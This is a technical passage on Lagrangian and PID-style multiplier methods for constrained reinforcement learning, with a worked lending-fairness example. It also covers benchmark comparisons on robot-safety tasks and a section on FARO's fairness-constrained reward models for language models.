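Suppose a bank makes one kind of decision, each approval brings a reward of 1 and a cost of 1, and the average cost may be at most 0.5. If the bank approves with probability $p$, then $L=p-\lambda(p-0.5)$. At $\lambda=0.4$, $L$ is highest when the bank always approves, and at $\lambda=1.6$, when it never approves. The maximum is 0.8 in both cases. This maximum over $p$, $g(\lambda)$, is lowest at $\lambda=1$, where it equals 0.5. That is also the return of the best permitted policy, which approves half the time.

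### When the reversed problem has the same value

Reversing the order of a minimum and a maximum can change the result, and the difference is called the duality gap. *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap* (Paternain, Chamon and colleagues, 2019) proves that this gap is zero for constrained Markov decision processes if rewards and costs are bounded and at least one policy meets every constraint with a margin (Slater's condition).

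The return is not a concave function of the policy's probabilities, so the proof instead describes a policy by the discounted frequencies $x(s,a)$ from the linear program of Wen and colleagues. Return and cost are both linear in these frequencies. Given any weighted average of two policies' frequencies, some policy, possibly a random one, produces it. The best achievable return is therefore a concave function of the cost limit. Together with Slater's condition, this makes the duality gap zero.

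*Convergence and sample complexity of natural policy gradient primal-dual methods* (2022) calls Slater's condition mild in practice, since designers usually know a policy that satisfies it. In lending, approving everyone with the same probability satisfies it for any positive tolerance, because the disparity is zero. The condition fails when the tolerance is zero, because no policy has an absolute disparity below zero.

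The theorem also requires the constraint to be a cumulative cost, so it covers the target band for true positive rates but not the ratio of totals. If the limit must hold for every plausible set of transition probabilities, the duality gap can be positive, as *Rectified Robust Policy Optimization for Model-Uncertain Constrained Reinforcement Learning without Strong Duality* (2025) shows with a small example. This applies to a bank that is unsure how loans change credit scores and wants to be fair in every case.

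Real policies are neural networks with limited capacity. Suppose the network can imitate any policy with a total error of at most $\epsilon$ in its action probabilities in each state. Paternain and colleagues then bound the loss in value by

$$\big(B_0+\|\lambda^\star_\epsilon\|_1B\big)\frac{\epsilon}{1-\gamma},$$

where $B_0$ and $B$ are the largest possible reward and cost per step, and $\lambda^\star_\epsilon$ is the best multiplier for a slightly stricter constraint. With both bounds equal to 1, a multiplier of 2, $\gamma=0.99$ and $\epsilon=0.01$, the loss is at most 3, on a scale where the return can reach 100.

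### Why the trained network may still break the limit

Zero duality gap means that the primal and dual problems have the same optimal value, but it doesn't guarantee that the best $\lambda$ leads to the best policy. In the one-decision bank at $\lambda=1$, every approval probability gives $L=0.5$, so a policy that approves everyone scores as well as any other. The bank approves everyone when $\lambda$ is slightly below 1 and no one when it is slightly above 1, so no value of $\lambda$ singles out the policy that approves half.

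*State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues, 2021) illustrates this failure with an agent that moves between a central location and two outer ones. From the center it must move to one of the outer locations, where it can then stay or return. It has to spend at least a third of its time in each outer location and as much of the rest as possible in the center. Choosing between its two options with a fair coin at every step is optimal. But with fixed multipliers, the agent spends half its time in the center if both multipliers are below 1, and stays forever in one outer location if that location's multiplier is the larger and above 1. If both are exactly 1, all policies score the same.

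They then trained an agent with continuously updated multipliers for 400,000 short episodes. The agent kept switching between always staying and always leaving instead of settling on the coin toss, and met the requirements only on average over time. The policy also lagged behind the multipliers. One multiplier passed 1 around episode 382,000, but the policy did not change until about episode 390,000. Engineers therefore can't assume that the network they have when they stop training is close to optimal or meets the constraint. PPO changes probabilities gradually, so training passes through intermediate policies, but stopping at a good one is partly luck.

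Calvo-Fullana and colleagues expect the problem to be widespread, since constrained problems often require random policies, as in the minority coin toss of Wen and colleagues, while an unconstrained problem with a fixed $\lambda$ always has a solution that isn't random. Calvo-Fullana and colleagues therefore give the policy $\lambda$ as an extra input and keep updating $\lambda$ after deployment. They prove that long-run averages then meet the constraints. A bank using this method could favor one group for a while and then the other, which would satisfy a limit on a ratio of totals but violate a per-step limit most of the time.

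The theory also assumes that the policy is nearly optimal for each $\lambda$ before $\lambda$ changes, but Lagrangian PPO changes $\lambda$ after one round of policy updates. Paternain and colleagues tested how much this matters in a grid world where the agent had to avoid an unsafe bridge with 99% probability. Solving the inner problem exactly made the gap effectively vanish. With a single policy-gradient step per update, the gap shrank more slowly, and their theory guarantees only that it reaches a neighborhood of zero. Spoor, Serra-Gómez and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Practical Understanding of Lagrangian Methods in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, state that updating $\lambda$ automatically does not guarantee that the policy will meet the cost limit. In the robot experiments of *Safety-Gymnasium* (2023), Lagrangian PPO finished one task with an average cost of 63.9 against a limit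 of 25.

### One training iteration

Each round of training has five steps.

1. The program runs the current policy for a batch of episodes and records the reward and cost of every step.
2. Two critics, which are networks that predict future reward and future cost from each state, turn these records into a reward advantage $A_r$ and a cost advantage $A_c$ for every action. A positive $A_c$ means that the action leads to more cost than the policy's average action in the same state.
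3. The program combines the two into one mixed advantage, $$A=\frac{A_r-\lambda A_c}{1+\lambda}.$$
4. It takes the usual clipped PPO step with $A$ in place of the ordinary advantage, then refits both critics to the new data.
5. It compares the average cost per episode with the limit $d$ and updates $\lambda$, replacing any negative result with zero.

Dividing by $1+\lambda$ makes the weights on reward and cost add up to 1. Without it, raising $\lambda$ from 1 to 20 would make the cost term 20 times as large, and the gradients would grow with it. The division doesn't change the sign of the advantage, so PPO still encourages and discourages the same actions.

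Implementations of Lagrangian PPO differ. The code of OmniSafe, a public library for safe reinforcement learning, updates $\lambda$ before the policy, while its guide, *Lagrangian Methods*, describes the opposite order. The order only determines whether a batch influences the policy through $\lambda$ immediately or one round later. A more important difference is that FSRL, another library, clips the reward term but not the cost term. Its objective therefore keeps improving with larger policy changes that reduce cost, and only a separate check on the size of the update can stop them. Two experiments that both report "PPO-Lagrangian" may therefore have used different objectives.

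### The default settings, and what Adam does to λ

SafePO's *Lagrangian Methods* documents a widely available version with a cost limit of 25, an initial $\lambda$ of 0.001 and a learning rate for $\lambda$ of 0.035. For the same library, Safety-Gymnasium lists 20,000 steps per round, up to 40 passes over the data, a clipping range of 0.2 and a discount factor of 0.99. The limit of 25 applies to the total cost per episode in robot tasks and has no meaning for a disparity, which cannot exceed 1.

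The optimizer for $\lambda$ is Adam, not the plain rule $\lambda+\eta(J_C-d)$ that most descriptions give. Adam divides each step by a running estimate of the gradient's size. In an example from SafePO's documentation, the average episode cost is 50, which is 25 above the limit. The plain rule would add $0.035\times25=0.875$ to $\lambda$. Adam's first step adds about 0.035, and it would add nearly the same if the cost were 26. If violations stay the same size, $\lambda$ therefore needs about 29 updates to reach 1, which take 580,000 of the 10 million steps in a standard SafePO run.

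For fairness constraints the effect is reversed, and Adam takes larger steps than the plain rule. If the disparity exceeds its tolerance by 0.15, the plain rule with a learning rate of 0.035 adds only about 0.005 to $\lambda$, while Adam again adds about 0.035. Adam also scales each multiplier's steps separately, which largely corrects for the larger violations produced by groups with more applicants. The library's multi-agent version uses plain gradient steps with a learning rate of 0.78, so a learning rate means little unless the researcher also names the optimizer. The next section covers how these settings affect return and cause $\lambda$ to oscillate.

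### A lending example

Take a bank whose disparity is 0.20, with a tolerance of 0.05, a step size of 0.5 and the plain update rule. Each update adds

$$0.5\times(0.20-0.05)=0.075$$

to $\lambda$ for as long as the disparity stays at 0.20. Now consider approving a good applicant from the group that already has the higher true positive rate. The loan is profitable, with $A_r=1$, but it widens the gap, with $A_c=2$. Starting from $\lambda=0$, the mixed advantage changes as follows.

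| Updates | λ | Mixed advantage |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1.00 |
| 4 | 0.300 | 0.31 |
| 6 | 0.450 | 0.07 |
| 7 | 0.525 | −0.03 |
| 8 | 0.600 | −0.13 |

At $\lambda=0.3$ the combined advantage is $(1-0.6)/1.3=0.31$, so PPO still makes the approval more probable. At $\lambda=0.6$ it is $(1-1.2)/1.6=-0.13$, so PPO makes the approval less probable. The sign changes at $\lambda=A_r/A_c=0.5$.

Suppose the bank responds and the disparity falls to 0.02. Each update now lowers $\lambda$ by 0.015, a fifth of the speed at which it rose. A small tolerance always produces this asymmetry. With $\omega=0.05$, a disparity of zero lowers $\lambda$ by 0.025 per update, while the largest possible disparity raises it by 0.475. The bank may therefore keep rejecting profitable applicants for some time after the disparity has fallen below $\omega$.

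The value $A_c=2$ is realistic only if the designer has put the two advantages on similar scales, because a single loan hardly changes the disparity of a whole run. If a group has 1,000 applicants who would repay, accepting one more of them raises its true positive rate by 0.001. With $A_c=0.001$, $\lambda$ would have to reach 1,000 before the approval above became unattractive, which would take more than 13,000 updates. OmniSafe can standardize both advantages, but $\lambda$ is then a relative weight and no longer the penalty per unit of disparity.

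### Two multipliers for two groups, and more for several

The absolute value in $|q_1-q_2|\le\omega$, where $q_g$ is the true positive rate of group $g$, is awkward for this method, since it is not a sum of costs even when $q_1-q_2$ is. The remedy is to write it as two one-sided constraints, $q_1-q_2\le\omega$ and $q_2-q_1\le\omega$, each with its own multiplier. The Lagrangian becomes

$$J-\lambda_+(q_1-q_2-\omega)-\lambda_-(q_2-q_1-\omega)=J-(\lambda_+-\lambda_-)(q_1-q_2)+\omega(\lambda_++\lambda_-).$$

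Only the difference $\lambda_+-\lambda_-$ affects the policy. In the lending example, if group 1 is ahead by 0.20, $\lambda_+$ rises by 0.075 per update. $\lambda_-$ would change by $0.5\times(-0.20-0.05)=-0.125$, so it stays at zero. If training overshoots and group 2 is more than 0.05 ahead, $\lambda_-$ starts to rise and $\lambda_+$ falls.

With several constraints, the mixed advantage is $(A_r-\sum_i\lambda_iA_{c,i})/(1+\sum_i\lambda_i)$. The number of multipliers depends on which groups the designer compares. Comparing every pair of $k$ groups requires $k(k-1)$ multipliers. *Fairness Aware Reward Optimization* (Choi, Subramaniam and colleagues, 2026) compares each group only with one reference group, which takes $2(k-1)$. Keeping every group inside a band around a fixed target takes $2k$.

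| Groups | Every pair | One reference group | Fixed target |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| 4 | 12 | 6 | 8 |
| 9 | 72 | 16 | 18 |

Combining three categories of gender with three of employment already produces nine groups. Using a reference group requires the fewest multipliers but loosens the constraint. If the reference group has a rate of 75% and the tolerance $\omega$ is 0.05, two other groups may have rates of 70% and 80%, 10 points apart. Halving $\omega$ restores the 5-point limit for every pair.

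Comparisons between groups need half as many critics as multipliers, because the two directions of a comparison have opposite cost advantages and can share a critic. A fixed target instead requires two critics per group, one for each multiplier. OmniSafe's guide lists tasks with several costs as one of the method's difficulties.

### How a small group makes λ unreliable

The program doesn't know the true disparity. It estimates it from a batch, and for equal opportunity only the applicants who would repay count. Suppose the bank accepts 70% of them in both groups, so the true disparity is zero, and that a batch contains 200 such applicants from group 1 and 20 from group 2. The standard error of the estimated difference is

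$$\sqrt{\frac{0.7\times0.3}{200}+\frac{0.7\times0.3}{20}}\approx0.11,$$

about twice the tolerance of 0.05. Almost all of it comes from the 20 people in group 2. Roughly 64% of batches would show a violation, although the policy is perfectly fair.

These errors do not cancel if a single multiplier responds to the absolute disparity. The average absolute error is about 0.086, which is 0.036 above the tolerance. With a step size of 0.5, $\lambda$ therefore rises by about 0.018 per update on average, even though there is no real unfairness. After about 28 updates it passes 0.5, the point at which the bank in the earlier example began to turn away a profitable applicant. Two one-sided multipliers are much safer because positive and negative errors cancel in each, and subtracting the tolerance lowers both by 0.025 per update on average. They still rise above zero from time to time, because the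 program sets negative values to zero and keeps positive ones.

An error in $\lambda$ is also worse than an error in one applicant's advantage, since the same $\lambda$ applies to every decision in the batch. More data would reduce the error most directly, but to bring the standard error down to 0.025, the bank would need about 670 applicants from each group who would repay in every batch. Averaging over several batches also helps, but then $\lambda$ responds to policies that the bank no longer uses. Choi and colleagues' fairness guarantee includes a similar term that shrinks as the square root of the smallest group's size grows, so collecting more people from the largest group doesn't reduce it.

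### Fairness multipliers in a language model's reward

FARO, a method from Choi and colleagues, applies the Lagrangian idea one stage earlier. Developers often tune a language model on human preferences by first fitting a reward model, which scores responses, and then using reinforcement learning to train the language model to produce high-scoring responses. A penalty with weight $\beta$ keeps the language model close to its original version. FARO constrains the reward model and leaves the later reinforcement learning unchanged.

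Each training example is a pair of responses, one of which a person preferred. The reward model scores both responses and uses the difference to calculate the probability that the preferred one is better. FARO's version of demographic parity requires the average of this probability to be nearly the same for every demographic group. A second version also conditions on an attribute that may legitimately matter, such as age. A third, which FARO calls equalized odds, compares groups separately for pairs that the reward model ranks correctly and pairs that it ranks wrongly. This is an odd counterpart to the lending definition, which conditions on whether the borrower repays rather than on the model's own output.

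The multipliers start at zero. The program trains the reward model until it has nearly minimized the prediction error plus the violations weighted by the multipliers, then raises or lowers each multiplier and repeats. The fairness guarantee applies to the model's weights averaged over all rounds, and its proof assumes that the problem is convex. Training a neural network is not a convex problem, and Calvo-Fullana and colleagues warn that an average of policies is not the same as an average of their parameters, so the guarantee is doubtful for the networks people would use in practice.

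Two results concern the language model itself. The first is that its disparity can exceed the original model's by at most $\sqrt{2D}$, where $D$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far apart the two models are. This limit is loose, since a divergence of only 0.02 allows disparity to grow by 20 percentage points. The second is a claim about two policies trained from the same original model with the same $\beta$. The one trained with the fair reward should be at least as fair as the one trained with the ordinary reward, apart from a small error term.

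The short proof of this claim assumes that a smaller disparity in the reward always produces a smaller disparity in the policy, which is false if the original model is biased. Suppose that model picks the preferred response 80% of the time for group 1 and 50% for group 2. With $\beta=1$, a fair reward that favors the preferred response by 1 point in both groups raises these rates to 92% and 73%, which leaves most of the original gap. An unfair reward that favors it by 1 point for group 1 and 2.39 points for group 2 closes the gap by raising both rates to 92%.

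Choi and colleagues didn't test this step in their experiments, because they used the reward model to choose among answers and never trained a language model on it. They tried three small models on BBQ, a set of questions about social stereotypes. Many of the questions are ambiguous, and the right answer to those is that the text doesn't give enough information. The results for ambiguous questions under the demographic parity constraint were as follows.

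| Model | Bias score, original | Bias score, FARO | Accuracy, original | Accuracy, FARO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 14.73 | 6.81 | 63.91% | 63.20% |
| Phi-3-Mini | 11.91 | 9.15 | 42.14% | 46.55% |
| Qwen-2.5-1.5B | 11.44 | 9.11 | 58.97% | 59.18% |

The bias score fell by 54% for Gemma, 23% for Phi-3 and 20% for Qwen, with almost no loss of accuracy. The equalized odds version reduced it by only 5 to 12%. Across all versions and both types of question, accuracy fell by at most 1.9 percentage points. These figures compare FARO with the original language models, not with a reward model trained on the same data without constraints, so part of the improvement may come from the preference data rather than the multipliers.

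In another test, the reward model selected the best of ten generated responses to prompts that mention demographic groups, and a separate model rated the selected response's toxicity. For Gemma, average toxicity relative to an unselected response was 0.71 in the baseline and between 0.19 and 0.46 with FARO, depending on the constraint. For the other two models, it fell by less than a tenth. Equalized odds was the most effective constraint in this test, although it was the least effective for Gemma on BBQ.

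## How the multiplier's settings affect return and stability

The basic update for $\lambda$ tends to overshoot because it adds up past violations. Every update raises $\lambda$ while the cost is above its limit, so by the time the cost reaches the limit, $\lambda$ is higher than needed to hold it there, and the cost keeps falling. The cost rises again only after many updates have lowered $\lambda$, and the cycle repeats. *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods* (Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel, 2020) recognized this rule as integral control, in which a controller responds to the accumulated error. In its experiments with simulated robots, $\lambda$ oscillated a quarter of a cycle behind the cost, which is typical of a badly tuned integral controller.

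A smaller step size makes $\lambda$ adjust more slowly, so the policy can violate the constraint for many rounds before the penalty takes full effect.

### Adding terms for the present violation and its trend

Stooke and colleagues borrowed the proportional-integral-derivative (PID) controller, one of the most common devices in engineering. Let $\Delta_k=J_{C,k}-d$ be the violation in round $k$, negative if the cost is below its limit. The update is

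$$I_k=\max(0,\,I_{k-1}+\Delta_k),$$

$$\lambda_k=\max\big(0,\;K_P\Delta_k+K_I I_k+K_D\max(0,\,J_{C,k}-J_{C,k-1})\big).$$

The integral term $K_II_k$ is the basic update, with step size $K_I$. The proportional term $K_P\Delta_k$ depends only on the current violation, so it raises $\lambda$ immediately and stops when the violation ends. The derivative term responds to a rise in cost since the previous round, even if the cost is still below its limit. It is zero when the cost falls, so it never weakens the penalty. The integral term is still necessary because the other two are zero when the cost stays exactly at its limit, and only the accumulated sum can then keep $\lambda$ above zero.

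A small lending model shows the difference between integral and proportional-integral updates of $\lambda$. Group 1's true positive rate starts 20 percentage points above group 2's, and the tolerance is 5 points. At $\lambda=0.5$, the incentives for profit and fairness balance and the gap stays the same. For every 0.1 that $\lambda$ is above 0.5, the gap moves 8 points in group 2's favor by the next round, and below 0.5 it moves the other way. Both updates start from the ideal value of 0.5 and use $K_I=0.5$, and the second adds a proportional term with $K_P=1$. For simplicity, the model leaves out the second multiplier, which would limit a gap in favor of group 2.

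| Round | Gap, basic update | λ, basic update | Gap, with proportional term | λ, with proportional term |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20.0 | 0.58 | 20.0 | 0.73 |
| 2 | 14.0 | 0.62 | 2.0 | 0.53 |
| 3 | 4.4 | 0.62 | −0.4 | 0.48 |
| 4 | −5.0 | 0.57 | 1.3 | 0.48 |
| 5 | −10.3 | 0.49 | 3.1 | 0.49 |
| 6 | −9.6 | 0.42 | 4.2 | 0.49 |
| 8 | 6.8 | 0.39 | 5.0 | 0.50 |
| 10 | 20.6 | 0.52 | 5.0 | 0.50 |

Under the basic update, the gap is within its tolerance by round 3, but $\lambda$ is still 0.62, so the gap keeps moving past zero until group 2 is 10 points ahead. By round 10 the gap is back where it started, and in this model it keeps swinging indefinitely. With the proportional term, $\lambda$ jumps to 0.73 in the first round and drops as soon as the gap closes, so the gap settles at 5 points.

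Real training already has some damping, and the amount depends on the task. The proportional term adds more damping, as does an older remedy, a penalty on the squared violation. *SPPID* (2026) connects the two by showing that PID control of the multipliers corresponds to a family of methods based on the augmented Lagrangian, which includes such a penalty.

Stooke and colleagues tested a wide range of step sizes, $K_I$, on a simulated four-legged robot that had to reach goals while avoiding hazards. Under the basic update, raising $K_I$ shrank and shortened the swings in cost until they disappeared, but it also reduced the return. In a related task with $K_I=0.1$, the multiplier $\lambda$ jumped between extremes from one round to the next, which interfered with learning from the reward. Adding a proportional term removed most of the swings for any $K_I$ above 0.0001 and kept returns fairly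 high for $K_I$ up to about 0.1. This usable range covered about three orders of magnitude, so the step size needed much less precise tuning.

### Making λ independent of the reward's units

The right value of $\lambda$ depends on the units of the reward. If a bank counts profit in cents instead of dollars, its rewards become 100 times as large, so $\lambda$, its starting value and all three gains must also be 100 times as large to have the same effect. The balance between the reward and the fairness penalty can also shift during training as the policy improves.

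Stooke and colleagues solve this by rescaling the cost gradient to the length of the reward gradient:

$$\nabla L=\frac{1}{1+\lambda}\big(\nabla J-\lambda\beta\,\nabla J_C\big),\qquad \beta=\frac{\|\nabla J\|}{\|\nabla J_C\|}.$$

With the rescaling, reward and cost have equal influence on the update at $\lambda=1$, whatever their units, so 1 is a natural starting value. They call this property reward-scale invariance. In a simple navigation task, they multiplied all rewards by 0.1, 1 or 10. The three versions trained very differently without the rescaling and almost identically with it. The rescaling also changes the penalty per unit of cost from $\lambda$ to $\lambda\beta$.

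The best learning rate for the policy also depends on $\lambda$. Chen, Onyejizu and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptive Primal-Dual Method for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, trained Lagrangian PPO on a simulated car with $\lambda$ fixed at 1 or 5. Of the two learning rates they compared, 0.0006 was better at $\lambda=1$ and 0.0003 at $\lambda=5$. They therefore propose learning rates proportional to $1/L$ or $1/L^2$, where $L$ bounds how quickly the gradient of the Lagrangian can change. $L$ rises linearly with $\lambda$, so the learning rates shrink as $\lambda$ grows. Their derivation assumes a strongly convex problem, which they concede reinforcement learning generally is not.

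### Eight tasks and 2,480 training runs

In a study revised in March 2026, Spoor and colleagues compared automatic updates of $\lambda$ with fixed values on eight robot-safety tasks from Safety-Gymnasium. In four tasks, a robot has to move around a circle, reach goals, press buttons or push an object without entering forbidden areas or hitting hazards. In the other four, it has to run as fast as it can without breaking a speed limit.

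For each task, they trained PPO with 25 fixed values of $\lambda$ between 0.1 and 10. They then chose two cost limits per task and tested three methods at each: the basic update, a PID update, and the fixed $\lambda$ that, based on the first experiment, should just meet the limit. With ten random seeds per setting, this came to $8\times(25+3\times2)\times10=2{,}480$ runs of 35 million steps each. All runs used the rescaling described above.

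The fixed multiplier values form an approximate Pareto frontier of return against cost. Its slope at each point is the return that the policy loses when the cost limit becomes one unit stricter. At a policy that maximizes return minus $\lambda$ times cost, this slope equals $\lambda$, apart from the rescaling. In the circle task, the frontier is steep below a cost of about 20 and nearly flat above it. In the button task, the slope hardly changes. For Hopper, a one-legged robot, the frontier is steep below 25, flatter up to about 300, and then steep again. The basic update gave Hopper a return of 1,683 at both limits, although its average cost was 25 at the strict limit and 358 at the loose one.

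The fixed $\lambda$ that suited each limit varied just as widely. At a limit of 25, it was 0.73 for pushing and 4.33 for pressing buttons. For reaching goals, it was 2.31 at a limit of 25 and 4.67 at a limit of 10. The following table gives each method's average return and cost (in parentheses) for some of the 16 combinations of task and limit.

| Task | Limit | Fixed λ | Basic update | PID update |
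|---|---|---|---|---|
| Point Goal | 10 | 5.8 (8.5) | 6.6 (9.1) | 22.3 (27.5) |
| Point Goal | 25 | 23.8 (25.5) | 22.8 (25.5) | 24.7 (30.8) |
| Point Push | 25 | 5.0 (28.1) | 4.4 (25.4) | 5.5 (20.4) |
| Walker2d | 25 | 2,669 (3.0) | 3,128 (22.6) | 3,132 (29.8) |
| HalfCheetah | 400 | 4,089 (284) | 2,940 (315) | 3,366 (387) |
| Ant | 25 | −2,602 (0.5) | 3,387 (27.8) | 3,332 (18.6) |

In the first row, the PID update earned more than three times the return of the basic update, but its cost was almost three times the limit, so return alone is a poor basis for comparing them. Among the methods that met the limit, the basic update had the highest return in seven of the 16 combinations, the PID update in six and the fixed $\lambda$ in two. No method met the limit in the remaining combination, Point Goal at a limit of 25. The ranking within a task also changed with the limit. The basic update was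 best in three of the four navigation tasks at a limit of 10, and the PID update was best in three of them at a limit of 25.

The basic update was the more reliable of the two automatic methods. It exceeded the limit in four combinations, by at most 11%, while the PID update exceeded it in seven. However, Spoor and colleagues tested only one PID setting, with $K_P=K_I=0.0001$ and no derivative term, which was probably too slow for strict limits. In Point Goal at a limit of 10, the final violation was about 17.5, which adds 0.00175 to $\lambda$ per round. A violation of that size for all 1,750 rounds would raise $\lambda$ from its starting value of 1 to about 4, which is still below the 4.67 that the fixed method used.

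Another comparison supports this explanation. Belouadah, Kubler and Le Traon (2026), in *CSPO*, ran the PID update from the same software library on Point Goal with a cost limit of 25. Their final return was 6.4 and their final cost 25.1, while Spoor and colleagues reported a return of 24.7 and a cost of 30.8. The two teams used different starting values of $\lambda$ (0.001 and 1), different networks and different training lengths. Results for "PID Lagrangian" are therefore hard to interpret without knowing the settings used.

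Results also varied a lot between seeds. With the fixed $\lambda$ for HalfCheetah at a limit of 400, the average cost was 284 with a standard deviation of 428, so some runs broke the limit by a wide margin. Spoor and colleagues suggest that engineers might train with a stricter limit than the one they need. They also recommend testing every method at several limits, on both steep and flat parts of the frontier.

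### Newer ways to correct violations sooner

Several methods from 2026 add a correction that acts before $\lambda$ has caught up. Belouadah and colleagues call theirs constraint-sensitive policy optimization (CSPO). During a violation $g=J_C-d>0$, it replaces $\lambda$ with

$$\lambda_{\text{eff}}=\lambda+\alpha\,\frac{g}{\|\nabla g\|^2},$$

where $\nabla g$ is the gradient of the cost and $\alpha$, between 0 and 1, is the share of the violation that the correction aims to remove in one step. If a small change to the policy changes the cost a lot, the gradient is long and a gentle correction is enough. With $g=10$ and $\alpha=0.3$, a gradient of length 2 adds 0.75 to $\lambda$, and one of length 10 adds only 0.03. The correction is zero once the policy meets the limit, so it does not change which policies are optimal.

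In tests on nine robot tasks, with five seeds and a cost limit of 25, CSPO kept its average cost below the limit on every task. Its return was higher than that of the basic update on eight of them, though sometimes by less than the uncertainty. On HalfCheetah, however, the PID update also met the limit and had a higher return than CSPO (2,798 against 2,008). CSPO's clearest gain was that policies needed fewer training rounds to get back under the limit after a violation.

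| Task | Basic update | PID update | Squared penalty | CSPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Point Goal | 7.1 | 6.5 | 4.1 | 3.1 |
| Car Button | 11.8 | 12.3 | 5.0 | 4.5 |
| Ant | 14.0 | 8.9 | 4.6 | 5.2 |
| HalfCheetah | 26.3 | 9.3 | 3.2 | 8.2 |

The squared penalty is an earlier method, APPO, which adds an immediate penalty but does not adjust it for the length of the gradient. APPO accounts for most of the improvement in these tasks and is faster than CSPO in two of them. CSPO was also less sensitive than the basic update to the starting value of $\lambda$. It reached similar results from any starting value between 0.001 and 0.05, but 0.1 made it too cautious. With the basic update, high starting values often led to overly cautious policies, and low ones could cause long constraint violations.

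Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods*, use another controller from engineering, active disturbance rejection control (ADRC), which differs from PID in two ways. The target for the cost starts at the policy's current cost and moves smoothly down to the limit, so $\lambda$ does not have to close a large gap at once. The controller also continuously estimates the combined effect of everything else that changes the cost, such as noise and changes in the policy, and adjusts $\lambda$ to cancel it.

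In a race-car task with PPO, the share of training spent in violation was 81% under the basic update, 72% under PID and 47% under ADRC. The largest reduction in any of the paper's comparisons was 74%. The paper describes the method as robust to its settings, but changing one gain from 0.01 to 1 raised the violation rate in the race-car task from 20% to 70%, close to PID's 79% in the same test. These figures are for training, not the finished policy. At the end of training on a swimming robot, ADRC with PPO had a return of 29.4 and violated the limit in 14% of cases, compared with 30.1 and 28% for PID.

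A single $\lambda$ penalizes safe and dangerous states equally, which is too blunt for constraints that must hold in every state and not just on average. A neural network can produce a separate multiplier for each state, but this makes the oscillation worse. Raising the multiplier for one dangerous state also raises it for similar states that are safe, and the network may lose the penalty for a dangerous state once the policy stops visiting it. In *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning*, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026) add a squared penalty and train the network to match an explicit target, the old multiplier plus a multiple of the current violation, with negative results set to zero. On eight robot tasks, their training curves were steadier than those of an ordinary multiplier network. They built the method on soft actor-critic, which,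 unlike PPO, learns from stored experience, so the results may not carry over to PPO.

### What should carry over to fairness

These experiments all concern robot safety, and none measured a gap between groups of people, but some of their lessons should still apply to fairness constraints. The basic update accumulates violations in the same way whether it counts collisions or rejected borrowers, so the lag should occur in both cases. The problem of units is probably worse for fairness, since a disparity cannot exceed 1 while a bank's profit can be any size. The loss in return should also depend on the limit. A bank might lose almost no profit at a tolerance of 10 percentage points and a great deal at 5, so testing a single tolerance shows little about how much fairness constraints reduce return.

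The recommended settings will not carry over to fairness constraints. If a disparity stays 0.15 above its tolerance, the integral term in the PID setting of Spoor and colleagues adds 0.000015 to $\lambda$ per round, which would raise $\lambda$ by less than 0.03 over 1,750 rounds.

Noise weakens the faster updates because they respond to the latest measurement. In the earlier example with 20 good borrowers from the smaller group, the measured disparity had a standard error of about 0.11. The derivative term responds only to rises, so these random errors alone would add about $0.06K_D$ to $\lambda$ on average. Stooke and colleagues smooth the proportional and derivative terms to limit such effects. CSPO and reward-scale invariance both divide by the length of the cost gradient, and noise tends to make an estimated gradient longer than the true one. With a small group, both methods would therefore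 give fairness too little weight. Belouadah and colleagues acknowledge that noisy gradients make their scaling less effective.

Delay in measuring the disparity can also make the multiplier unstable. A simulator resets the population for each episode, so a new batch reflects the disparity under the current policy, unless the program averages it with older batches. A bank that trained on real customers could not reset the population. If it had accepted 600 of 1,000 good borrowers from a group, it would have to accept about the next 333 in a row to raise the group's overall rate from 60% to 70%, and $\lambda$ could keep rising throughout. In the lending model above, a measurement that is one round old is enough to make the swings grow under both updates. Cutting $K_P$ to 0.25 and $K_I$ to 0.05 lets the gap settle again, though more slowly. A slow and noisy disparity measurement therefore requires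 small gains, which remove much of the speed that makes these updates attractive.

Overshooting also does more harm when the constraint is fairness. A robot whose cost falls far below its limit only loses some return by being too cautious. A bank that overshoots may treat the other group unfairly, as in round 5 of the lending model, where group 2 was 10 points ahead.

Comparing several groups adds more multipliers that act on the same policy. *LOCU* (2026) tested PID updates on a robot task with several constraints and found that only a narrow range of settings, such as $K_I=0.001$, kept the costs reasonably steady near their limits. The wide range that Stooke and colleagues reported came from tasks with a single constraint. Fairness constraints are probably closer to the robot task, since accepting more applicants from one group changes its gap with every other group.

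## Fixed fairness penalties in the reward and the advantage

A fixed penalty subtracts the disparity, or its square, from the training objective, multiplied by a weight that the designer chooses before training. This weight sets how much return to trade for fairness, but the designer finds out how much disparity is left only after training. With a Lagrange multiplier, the designer instead sets the largest acceptable disparity, and the algorithm looks for the weight that achieves it.

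Suppose a bank's most profitable policy leaves a gap of 20 percentage points between two groups' true positive rates, and narrowing the gap to $b$ costs $5{,}000(0.20-b)^2$ in profit. A penalty of either $1{,}500\,b$ or $15{,}000\,b^2$ makes a gap of 5 points the best choice. Now suppose all profits and losses double, for instance because the bank makes larger loans.

| Method | Gap at first | Gap after profits double |
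|---|---|---|
| Fixed penalty on the gap | 5 points | 12.5 points |
| Fixed penalty on the squared gap | 5 points | 8 points |
| Multiplier with a tolerance of 5 points | 5 points | 5 points |

The squared penalty works better than the plain one because its marginal weight, $2\alpha b$ for a penalty of $\alpha b^2$, grows with the gap $b$. It acts like the proportional term of a PID controller without the integral term that would remove the remaining error. The weight shrinks as the gap closes, so a squared penalty never reaches zero disparity if the last step towards it lowers return at all. In this example, cutting the gap from 5 points to 1 would require raising $\alpha$ from 15,000 to 95,000.

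A fixed weight is simpler than a learned multiplier. The objective stays the same throughout training, so no multiplier can lag behind the policy and overshoot, and ordinary PPO code needs few changes. Most algorithms written between 2022 and 2025 specifically for long-term fairness use fixed weights, and they differ mainly in where they apply the penalty.

### R-PPO: a penalty in the reward

The most direct method changes the reward. Yu and colleagues call it R-PPO, for reward-only fairness-constrained PPO, and use it as a baseline. At each step it replaces the reward $r_t$ with

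$$r_t-\zeta\max(0,\ \Delta_t-\omega),$$

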